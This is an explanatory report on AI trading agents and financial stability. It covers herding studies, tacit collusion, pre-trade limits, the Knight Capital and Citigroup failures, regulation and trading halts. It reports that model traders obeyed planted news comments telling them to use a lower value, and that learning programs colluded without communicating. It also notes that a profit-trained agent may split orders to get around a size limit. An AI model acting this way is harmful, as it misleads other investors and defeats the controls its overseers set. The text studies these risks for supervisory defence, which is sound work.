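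A test with right and wrong answers avoids this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### Abler models and shared information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, applied the same reasoning to trading. They split each trader's order into two parts:

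a = λG + e.

G is the gap between a share's true value and its price, and λ is how strongly the trader responds to it. The rest, e, includes reactions to recent trends or analysts' opinions. If the traders' values of e have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is

(1 − r)σ² / n + rσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't.

To estimate r, the researchers gave 64 trading scenarios to seven models and compared e across all 21 pairs. The correlation was stronger in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. A regression on ability and on whether the two models came from the same company explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the test, and only ability was statistically significant. An average over an unlimited number of such models would still have about half the variance of a single model,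 so their n_eff could never exceed about two independent traders.

Reading this as evidence of shared mistakes has some problems. The scenarios varied in recent price trends and analysts' views as well as in G, so e includes sensible responses to both, and more capable models may simply respond to more of the information they are given. Weak models also answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation even if their underlying tendencies are the same. And each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests overstate how certain the results are.

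Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The market mixed copies of one model with traders that bought and sold at random. Each copy received a noisy estimate of the true value. The more copies there were, the more closely the price followed the value. When copies made up the whole market, the average distance between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three but placed the most cautious orders.

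The result reversed when every copy also received eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. A trader that accepts this claim lowers an estimate of $120 to between $92 and $96, so at a price of $100 it sells a share that it should buy. With only models trading, the average distance between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value was 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With harmless comments, it was 100% for all three.

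This is good evidence that false information does more damage when everyone trades on it, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Each run used copies of a single model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of identical comments. Three models are also too few to show that more capable models do worse. The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so part of the harm came from obeying instructions planted in the news, which developers can train models to resist.

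### Language models in a herding experiment

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders take turns to buy, sell or pass on an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can also see the earlier trades, which the current price reflects. Traders herd when they follow the crowd regardless of their own signal.

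Hansen and Lee tested four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In the two main versions of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for professionals. The models ignored their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when the models did so, they traded against the crowd.

This was partly because they overlooked what the price could tell them. In one case the price had fallen to 15.52 and a model had a bad signal. It reasoned that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30 and bought. But the price already implied a probability of only 15.52%. Combining that with the bad signal gives

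100 × (0.3 × 0.1552) / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 7.3,

so the model should have sold. Nearly two thirds of the models' written explanations valued the asset from the private signal alone.

Herding can also be profitable. In the second version, the price moves too slowly because the market maker doesn't know whether the earlier trades contain any information. A trader who knows that those trades are informative should sometimes buy after a run of purchases, despite a bad signal. When Hansen and Lee told the models when this would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A real firm can't tell its model when herding is profitable, but training for profit would push the model toward herding too.

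In another variation, red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, although the instructions explained the colours, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. None of the Claude 3.5 copies was herding, but if every trader had used that model, they would all have traded the wrong way.

### Thirty investors in one fund

A working paper that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026 compares language models with programs that learn by trial and error. In Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, 30 of a fund's 50 investors must decide whether to withdraw their money. Those who leave receive 1. Those who stay receive

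2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and W is the number who leave. Departures hurt those who stay because the fund has to sell assets at a loss. With θ at 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Staying is best if the others stay, and leaving is best if they leave. This holds for any θ between 0.5 and a little over 0.75.

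The learning programs used a method called Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate Q of what an action earns and updates it after trying the action:

new Q = 0.9 × old Q + 0.1 × latest payoff.

After 500,000 rounds, the learners all left when θ was below a certain value and all stayed when it was above. The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1 with identical instructions. They all made the same choice when θ was very low or very high, but in the middle range some left and others stayed. Their reasoning showed that they had formed different expectations about what the others would do.

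The learners did worse when the fund could fail outright. θ was now the probability that the fund paid anything, so the average payoff didn't change. But the learners often withdrew even when θ was high. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody else leaves, and a learner correctly estimates the average payoff from staying at 1.6. Five failures in a row reduce its estimate to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94, which is less than the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The learner then leaves and gets no new evidence about staying unless it happens to experiment again. Its departure also lowers the payoff for everyone who stays. The language models calculated the average payoff and barely reacted to the change.

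*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents agreed more often when each received a different, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. An agent with a low estimate has reason to think that the others have low estimates too, which gives it some basis for predicting what they will do. The study tested only one language model, so agents built on other models might agree more readily even without these estimates.

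### Why the results differ

The three studies mean different things by acting alike:

| Agents | Information | What counts as acting alike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues' models | The same for all | Correlated orders after allowing for the gap between value and price | Common, especially among abler models |
| Hansen and Lee's models | A private signal each, plus earlier trades | Following the crowd whatever the private signal | Almost never, unless told when it pays |
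| Anand and colleagues' language models | The same for all | The same choice to leave or stay | Only when one choice is clearly best |
| Anand and colleagues' learners | The same for all, plus past payoffs | The same choice to leave or stay | Nearly always |

Language models can all sell at the same time without copying one another's trades, because they have all received the same news. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, so their experiment's design removes most of this risk. They state that their study does not cover the danger of many firms using similar models.

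The fund experiment differs because it sometimes has no single right answer. The best choice depends on what others will do, and a language model that decides only once can't learn that from experience, as the learners can after meeting the same opponents thousands of times. Language-model traders will therefore probably act alike after clear news, such as a profit warning, and be harder to predict in a panic, when investors mainly worry about what other investors will do.

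### How trading programs can collude without communicating

The learners in the fund all lost by acting together, but coordination can also be profitable. In tacit collusion, competitors earn more than they would under competition, without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

Suppose that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and two trading programs both have this information. Every share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

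| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 each | $6.67 | $1,111 each |
| Both hold back | 250 each | $5.00 | $1,250 each |
| Only one holds back | 375 and 250 | $6.25 | $1,406 and $938 |

A program that stops holding back gains $156 once. If the other then competes too, each earns $139 less in every later round, so the first program loses more than it gained after two such rounds. The programs don't need to exchange messages because each can work out from the price how much the other bought. A learning program may earn more from heavy buying once and less afterwards, lower its estimate of what heavy buying earns, and settle on 250 shares. Other investors lose out because the price reflects half of the good news instead of two thirds.

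As Hansen and Lee summarise it, a 2025 study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found such behaviour in simulated markets, where reinforcement learners coordinated their trades and earned profits above the competitive level. Programs can also reach this outcome without punishing rivals. Anand and colleagues compare their fund learners with an earlier result by Dou and colleagues, which they call "algorithmic stupidity", in which programs adopt strategies that game theory would rule out. For example, programs that lose money on a few large orders may stop trying them, just as the fund learners stopped choosing to stay after a few failures. If all the programs trade too little, they all profit.

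Anand and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which programs that set product prices learned to collude, including some that used language models. In a real market, competitors come and go and firms change their software, which should make a stable pattern harder to learn. But programs that trade the same few securities thousands of times a day may interact often enough to learn one. If they did, investigators would find no incriminating messages, which would make it harder to decide who is liable.

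Dou and Goldstein have since studied agents that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), their new research shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The DeepSeek agents that sold after large price falls in Wang and Saxena's tests behaved partly like these investors.

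The idea that speculators exploit such investors is older. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) describes a model from 1990 in which speculators with good news buy more than the news justifies because they expect trend followers to buy later. For example, they might push a share up by $3 on news worth $2, wait until trend followers have raised it by another dollar, and sell. A program that evaluates each trade by its immediate result would avoid overpaying at the first step, but an agent that plans can weigh the overpayment against the later sale. Dou and Goldstein's result concerns what such agents could do and is not evidence that any are doing it.

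### How much different models would help

Ross and colleagues provide a way to estimate the benefit of using different models. They divide the variance of e into a part A that agents share only with others from the same model family, a part P that all agents share, and a part I that is unique to each agent. The correlations are then

same family: (A + P) / (A + P + I)

different families: P / (A + P + I).

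Begin and colleagues measured average error correlations of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If every model's errors divide up in the same way, 28% of the variance is shared only within a model family, 40% is shared by all the models and 32% is individual to each copy. Using different models removes only the 28%. The 40% remains, and it includes misconceptions that all the models picked up from similar training texts.

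By the formula, ten different models would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters instead of 1.4. If a market used two models, with five copies of each, 20 of the 45 pairs would still share a model. The average correlation would be about 0.52, and the ten would be worth only 1.8 independent forecasters. Different instructions can also help. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model separate roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, r fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without measurable harm to accuracy.

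Ross and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that buying from more companies does not address the main cause of correlation, because sharing a provider did not predict it in their panel. But they list only two models from each of four companies, so at most four pairs shared a provider, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Two models from one company can also differ a lot, so the finding is consistent with the high correlation between copies of one model.

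Diversity is useful only if the added models are good. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the hardest model to replace in the best forecasting group was only the third most accurate on its own, but its errors were the least similar to the others'. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared models with prediction markets, and the model whose errors least resembled the market's still forecast poorly on the most uncertain questions. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that choosing the most dissimilar models did not consistently improve predictions. A firm would therefore have to measure both the models' accuracy and how closely their errors are correlated, since a supplier's name is a poor guide to either. The firm also has little incentive to use anything but the best model it can get, because most of the benefit of variety goes to the rest of the market.

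### Testing many firms together

A check on one firm cannot measure r, because r describes the relation between firms. Suppose that each of 20 firms trades an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $10 million. The standard deviation of their combined trading is

$10 million × √(20 × (1 + 19r)).

This is about $45 million if r is 0, $145 million if r is 0.5, and $200 million if r is 1. An examiner who visits the firms separately finds $10 million at each one in all three cases.

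A firm could give its own inputs to several public models and check whether they would all place the same order, but it still wouldn't know its rivals' instructions or positions, or how many of them use those models. A supervisor could run a joint stress test that sends the same invented news and prices to test versions of many firms' systems. It would record the orders, calculate r and compare the total with the liquidity likely to be available. To test for the feedback loop, it could work out the new price and send it to the firms for a second round. To separate the causes, it could repeat the exercise with different news for each firm, or with one firm's model replaced.

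The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulator called *Project Logos* (2026). It will put agents based on language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The aims listed on the project's poster include identifying what drives correlated behaviour, examining how stress amplifies it, and exploring ways to influence the agents. The project page of 4 June 2026 describes the work as ongoing and gives no results. The project can help supervisors design a joint test but can't replace one, because it simulates portfolio managers and not the systems that firms use.

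Joint tests would have weaknesses. Firms could tune their systems to familiar scenarios, and a supplier could update its model the week after the test. The ECB experiment also suggests that small changes in who knows what can alter the result, so a supervisor would need many scenarios. Collusion would be even harder to detect, because it develops over repeated trading and would not show up in a single scenario. The supervisor would have to let the firms' programs trade against one another for thousands of rounds and check whether their profits stayed above the competitive level.

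## Order limits and shut-offs inside the trading firm

A trading firm's pre-trade controls can stop an order that is far too large, badly priced or endlessly repeated, but not an ordinary order sent for a bad reason. If these controls fail, the firm can use its kill switch. Simple limits should have stopped the orders that Knight Capital sent in 2012 and Citigroup sent in 2022, and the regulators explained in their decisions why the limits did not.

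### One order and seven checks

Suppose that Norvale's shares trade at $50 and that investors trade about a million of them on a normal day. A trading firm owns 30,000. Its algorithm wants to sell 20,000 of them for at least $49.70 each, and the firm has set these limits (all invented):

| Check | The firm's limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | No sale below $47.50, 5% under the market price | $49.70 |
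| Maximum size | 50,000 shares | 20,000 shares |
| Maximum value | $2.5 million | $994,000 |
| Position limit | At most 50,000 shares short | 10,000 shares still owned after the sale |
| Loss limit | $200,000 a day | $12,000 lost so far |
| Message rate | 100 messages a second | 3 messages |
| Duplicate check | No identical order within one second | No earlier order |

A firm is short when it has sold shares it does not own and will have to buy later. The order passes all seven checks, and the exchange fills it.

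Suppose the exchange's confirmation gets lost inside the firm. The algorithm treats the order as unsent and sends it again 200 milliseconds later. The copy has a normal price, size and value, and would leave the firm only 10,000 shares short, so it passes six checks before the duplicate check stops it.

Without a duplicate check, the position limit would stop the fifth order, after the first four had sold 80,000 shares and left the firm 50,000 short. The limit works this way only if the firm counts orders as soon as it sends them. Otherwise, the algorithm could send dozens before the first trade showed up in the firm's position.

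The other limits catch different mistakes:

| Mistake | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm offers the shares at $4.97 | Price collar |
| It tries to sell 200,000 shares | Maximum size |
| It picks the wrong company and offers 20,000 shares worth $600 each | Maximum value |
| It changes its order 500 times a second | Message rate |
| It buys 10,000 shares at $50.05, sells them at $49.95 and starts again | Loss limit, after 188 rounds |
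| It compares earnings of $0.42 with a forecast of $0.80 | None |

If a faulty program gets past these checks, somebody has to use the kill switch. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to firms from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, lets them combine switches with procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset of them, at once. To withdraw a subset, the firm has to know which algorithm sent each order, or it will have to stop every program in order to stop a faulty one.

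A kill switch cannot reverse a trade. If the firm used the switch after the fourth order, it would still be 50,000 shares short, and someone would have to decide how quickly to buy them back. Switching off trading systems can also take buyers out of a falling market, as it did in the 2010 Flash Crash.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order outright, while a soft block gives a warning that the trader can override. The firm in the example might set a soft block at 30,000 shares and a hard block at 50,000. An order for 40,000 would wait until a trader confirmed it, and nobody on the trading desk could send one for 60,000.

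Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a block that a trader or the trading desk can override is not a hard block, and traders must not get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller pieces. For soft blocks, the briefing recommends requiring the trader to do something active, such as retyping the order. A single click is too easy, as the Citigroup case showed.

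Some very large orders are genuine, so firms need a way to let them through. The EU's rules allow this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if risk management staff verify the order and a designated person authorises it.

Blocking an order is not always safe. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), issued by the British financial regulator, describes how a Citigroup client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank in May 2018, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2,000,000 shares into the closing auction. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring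 system had not linked the two orders, whereas a control that treated them as a pair would have held back both.

### Why the limit should run outside the algorithm

The fault that causes a bad order can also disable a check inside the same program. For example, an algorithm that miscounts its sales will misapply any position limit that relies on that count. A separate program can keep its own count from the exchange's confirmations and reject the order even if it passes the algorithm's own check.

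American rules likewise require a broker to have direct and exclusive control of the financial checks on its customers' orders. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker can use another company's software for these checks only if that company is independent of the customer.

ESMA recommends hard-coding the limits of hard blocks inside the algorithm where possible. The algorithm then never produces an excessive order, and it can plan around the limit. A firm that does this should still have a limit outside the algorithm. An outside limit matters even more with a language model, because the model can misread a limit written into its instructions, or a planted message can contradict it. The published agents that Wang and Saxena audited lacked outside limits.

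The outside check also needs its own data. If it takes its prices from the same broken feed as the algorithm, both will calculate the same wrong value. If the check's data is missing, it should reject the order, because otherwise a failed feed would disable the check.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router received large "parent" orders and split them into small "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

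| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function of the router called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers. |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody tests Power Peg again. |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code, which reuses the flag that once switched on Power Peg. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
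| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before trading opens at 9:30. |
| The next 45 minutes of trading | The eighth server runs Power Peg. |

Power Peg was supposed to stop when

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ = Q,

where Q is the number of shares in the parent order and each c is the number traded by one child order. Without the counter, the function never registered that it had reached Q and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

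Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. It made almost 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have caught nothing. Knight's existing checks could not help because they came at earlier stages, and the fault was in the last program before the exchange. Knight needed a check on the router's output, such as comparing the number of shares in the orders it sent with the number in the orders it received.

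A working firm-wide limit could also have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and was short another $3.15 billion. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and Knight held them in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Instead, Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

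The staff had no written procedure for such an incident and tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made the problem worse because Power Peg then started on those servers too.

Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, though the loss also depended on what Knight got for the positions it still held when the orders stopped. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those minutes and the price moved by over 10%.

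Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally review them, though they look like an obvious warning in hindsight. The more serious omission followed an incident in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved without considering whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the Market Access Rule, which had been in force for about a year when the router failed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

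### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the units by the previous day's price. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the screen showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of that size.

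The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with 18 lines visible at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling down. A further window gave the correct remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's notice allows a reconstruction of what happened to the basket:

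| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

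So much got through because the hard limits applied to each company's shares and not to the whole basket. At $2 billion per company, the limit on value would have allowed a basket of 349 companies to reach $698 billion. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million, which would still allow $87 billion. Limits on single items add up, so a basket needs its own limit. Citigroup's New York desk had had a basket limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft block at $100 million, and on that day its warning could not show the basket's value because of the missing price data.

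Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and did not review it again until after the incident. The control suspended only eight orders. A firm has good reason to loosen a limit that keeps interrupting genuine trades, but it should set a date for restoring the original limit.

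The trader's choice of algorithm probably limited the damage most. It spreads sales over the day, so only small slices reached the exchanges in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

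The two British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised the bank for testing each system separately and never running a test that followed an order through all of them. Such a test could have revealed that a missing price turned into −1 on one screen and disabled a warning on the next.

### What the rules require

The Market Access Rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to brokers with direct access to American securities markets. In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II, the main law on investment services, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective systems and controls. RTS 6, a technical standard adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), sets out the details.

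| | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders | Price, size and duplicates | Price, value, size, message rate and repeated use of a strategy |
| Limits on total exposure | For each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits for the firm |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Required |
| Testing before use | Not mentioned | Required, away from live trading |
| Alerts during trading | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Within five seconds of the event |
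| Annual approval | The chief executive certifies the controls | Senior management approves a validation report |

The American rule is shorter but more flexible than the table suggests, because it also contains a general duty to manage the risks of market access. The SEC found that Knight had broken this duty by installing new code without adequate controls. But according to the SEC staff's 2014 answers, the rule does not cover futures, so it would not have applied to the futures sale that set off the Flash Crash.

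Neither text sets a number for the limits. The American staff ask for reasonable business judgement, and ESMA leaves the thresholds to each firm. One figure could hardly suit both a pension fund's broker and a high-frequency trader. But a firm can have every required control and still set its limits too high to be useful, as Citigroup did with its $2 billion limit. Certification does not solve this. Knight's chief executive signed a statement five months before the failure, but it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

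ESMA (2026) published its briefing on 26 February as non-binding guidance for national regulators. It followed a review of pre-trade controls prompted by the flash crash in Nordic share markets in 2022, for which Citigroup's sales were the trigger. Several parts address the faults described above:

- Firms should apply limits to both parent and child orders, and check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. This would have stopped Power Peg.
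- A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. It must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent, and should help to set the limits itself.
- Many soft blocks at once should alert the staff who monitor trading.

The rules on outsourcing may be the hardest to follow. A firm needs some understanding of a system to choose sensible limits for it, and most firms in the Bank of England's survey did not claim to understand their suppliers' AI systems deeply.

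### Whether the rules fit AI trading agents

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply when an AI agent sets the price of an order, even if a person must approve the order. They do not apply when the agent only suggests an investment and a person then chooses the size, price and timing.

The rules are also written for software that stays the same until somebody changes it. RTS 6 requires firms to record what was changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. This works when a developer rewrites a formula. But a system that learns from each day's trades changes without a developer, and an agent that keeps notes for later use can start to behave differently even though its code and model are the same.

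ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include retraining a model and replacing a data feed. Replacing a feed is especially relevant when one system acts on another's output. Suppose an algorithm sells 50,000 shares multiplied by the strength of a news score between 0 and 1. The old news software rarely gave more than 0.4, so orders seldom exceeded 20,000 shares. If a new language model frequently gives 0.9, orders will often reach 45,000 shares, even though the trading algorithm hasn't changed. ESMA asks firms to set limits with the full range of signals their systems may receive in mind, including those from AI.

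The briefing also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains its agent every night, compares the new version with the previous one on 1,000 fixed cases, and repeats the full set of tests only if more than 20 decisions differ. If 10 decisions change each night, the firm never repeats the full tests, but after 30 nights up to 300 decisions could differ from those of the last fully tested version. The firm should instead compare each new version with that fully tested one.

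India has a stricter rule for "black box" algorithms, whose logic users cannot see, when they are offered to private investors. A February 2025 circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India requires the provider to register such an algorithm again whenever its logic changes. In a consultation paper that June, the regulator proposed that firms test AI models away from live trading and keep monitoring them in use, because their behaviour can change. Repeat registration is workable for a strategy that a developer revises twice a year, but one that adjusts itself after every trading day would need about 250 registrations a year, unless the regulator decided that such adjustments leave the logic unchanged. Continuous monitoring suits these systems better, but it detects a harmful change only after the system has begun to trade on it.

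Testing can establish less about an agent than about a fixed formula. If an agent has a probability p of making a serious mistake in any one decision, the chance that it passes n independent tests without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a firm can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But at that rate, an agent that makes 5,000 decisions a day could still fail five times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real trading, which is doubtful for a market crash or a new kind of false report.

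An order limit is much easier to test than an agent's decisions. If the limit is 50,000 shares, a developer can try orders for 50,000 and 50,001 and confirm that the system accepts the first and rejects the second, whatever reasoning produced them. This is the best argument for relying on controls outside the agent, since they limit the damage even if nobody can predict its decisions. They do not make bad decisions less likely, so an agent that stays within its limits can still lose money every day.

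An agent may also learn to get around a limit without intending to break a rule. If a check blocks an order for 60,000 shares, so that it earns nothing, but lets through three orders for 20,000 each, training for profit will favour the three smaller orders. Limits on the total position and on losses are harder to avoid by splitting orders, so they matter more for agents than a limit on each order.

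### Many firms, each within its limits

Suppose 40 firms trade Norvale's shares, and each may hold a short position of at most 50,000 shares. If they all act on the same misleading signal, their combined short position can reach 2 million shares, or two days' normal trading, even if every order passes every check. The Market Access Rule does not prevent this, because its thresholds apply to each customer and each broker separately.

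Lower limits are impractical. To cap the total at 100,000 shares, or 10% of a day's trading, each of the 40 firms could be at most 2,500 shares short. On most days that limit would block harmless trades, because some firms buy while others sell.

A broker with many customers is better placed than a single trading firm to detect many agents making the same trade. Robinhood, for example, could in principle detect that thousands of its customers' AI agents were selling the same share at once, but it would not know about agents at other brokers. Even if every broker monitored its customers' agents, the brokers' controls could combine to make a crisis worse. If 40 firms all stop trading after a 3% loss, their bids disappear at the same time, and the next seller gets a much lower price.

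## Trading halts across a whole market

When 40 firms sell the same share and each stays within its own limits, only someone who sees all their orders can stop the combined selling. An exchange can do this without finding out which system went wrong, because a trading halt stops everyone. American exchanges have one automatic halt for single shares and another for the whole stock market. Neither reliably stops a very fast crash, and researchers disagree about whether halts calm traders or make them rush to trade.

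### The single-share pause, step by step

After the 2010 Flash Crash, the American exchanges drew up a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved in 2012. It runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and works as follows when a price is falling:

1. A central data processor calculates a reference price, the average price of the share's trades over the past five minutes:

   R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

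The reference price, R, is an average of trade prices in which every trade counts equally, whatever its size. A new average replaces the old reference price only if the two differ by at least 1%, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. The processor sets a price band from R(1 − b) to R(1 + b), where b is the fraction by which prices may differ from R, and exchanges may not carry out trades outside it. If the lowest price any seller is asking drops to the bottom of the band, the share enters a "limit state", in which trading can continue at that price but no lower. The state ends if buyers take all the shares on offer there, or sellers cancel their offers, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then holds an auction to find a single price at which trading can restart. If there are too few buyers within the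 auction's price range, the exchange widens the range and waits another five minutes.

The same steps apply in reverse to a rising price. The width b depends on the share:

| Type of share | b |
|---|---|
| In the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 (an index of large companies), above $3 | 5%, or 10% from 3:35 p.m. |
| Other shares above $3 | 10% |
| From $0.75 to $3 | 20%, or 40% from 3:35 p.m. |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less, doubling from 3:35 p.m. |

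Suppose that Norvale, the invented pump maker, is in the Russell 1000 and that its trades over the last five minutes averaged $50.00. The band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. In a worse version of its earnings release, selling drives the lowest offer down to $47.50 at 10:00:12. If buyers take every share on offer by 10:00:20, the limit state ends after eight seconds and trading continues. If some of those offers remain at 10:00:27, trading pauses, and the auction can take place no earlier than 10:05:27.

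The band also falls during a crash. Suppose 200 more trades take place on the way down, at an average of $48.00. The average of all 600 trades is then $49.33, 1.3% below the old reference price. Once the old reference price has been in force for 30 seconds, the processor adopts the new one and the bottom of the band drops to $46.87. Because each trade counts equally in the average, algorithms that split a sale into hundreds of small orders pull the band down faster than a person who sells the same number of shares in a few large orders.

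### How a crash can escape the pause

In the original Norvale case the price fell 4%, to $48.00, and never touched the band. A deeper crash can also be over before a pause starts, because 15 seconds is a long time for trading algorithms. They can drive a share down 5%, leave it at the edge of the band for ten seconds and buy it back. The band is still useful in such a crash, since it prevents penny trades like those of 2010. But investors who sold at $47.50 have lost money, and no person has had a chance to step in.

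A slower fall can also avoid triggering a pause. If a share loses 1% a minute and trades arrive evenly, the five-minute average is close to the price two and a half minutes ago, so the current price is only about 2.5% below it. Even if the reference price lags by a further 1%, the share doesn't reach a 5% band, so it could lose 18% in 20 minutes without a pause. The moving average also prevented the pause from starting in the headline crashes that Wang and Saxena simulated.

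The band moves because a fixed one would stop trading every time real news changed what a company was worth, and would keep doing so until the next day. A more awkward gap is that the rule doesn't apply when the main market is closed, which is when most companies publish their results. That is why it did not pause Lyft's shares after the company's typing error.

### Halting the whole market

The market-wide halts, usually called circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

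| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the Flash Crash did not quite reach. The current 7% threshold would have stopped trading that afternoon.

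A halt gives people time to find out whether the news is true. The time they need varies a lot. An analyst found the $0.80 in Norvale's release within two minutes, but in 2008 United Airlines' denial appeared nine minutes after Nasdaq halted the shares, so a five-minute pause would have ended too soon. Buyers who withdrew their orders can also use the time to put them back.

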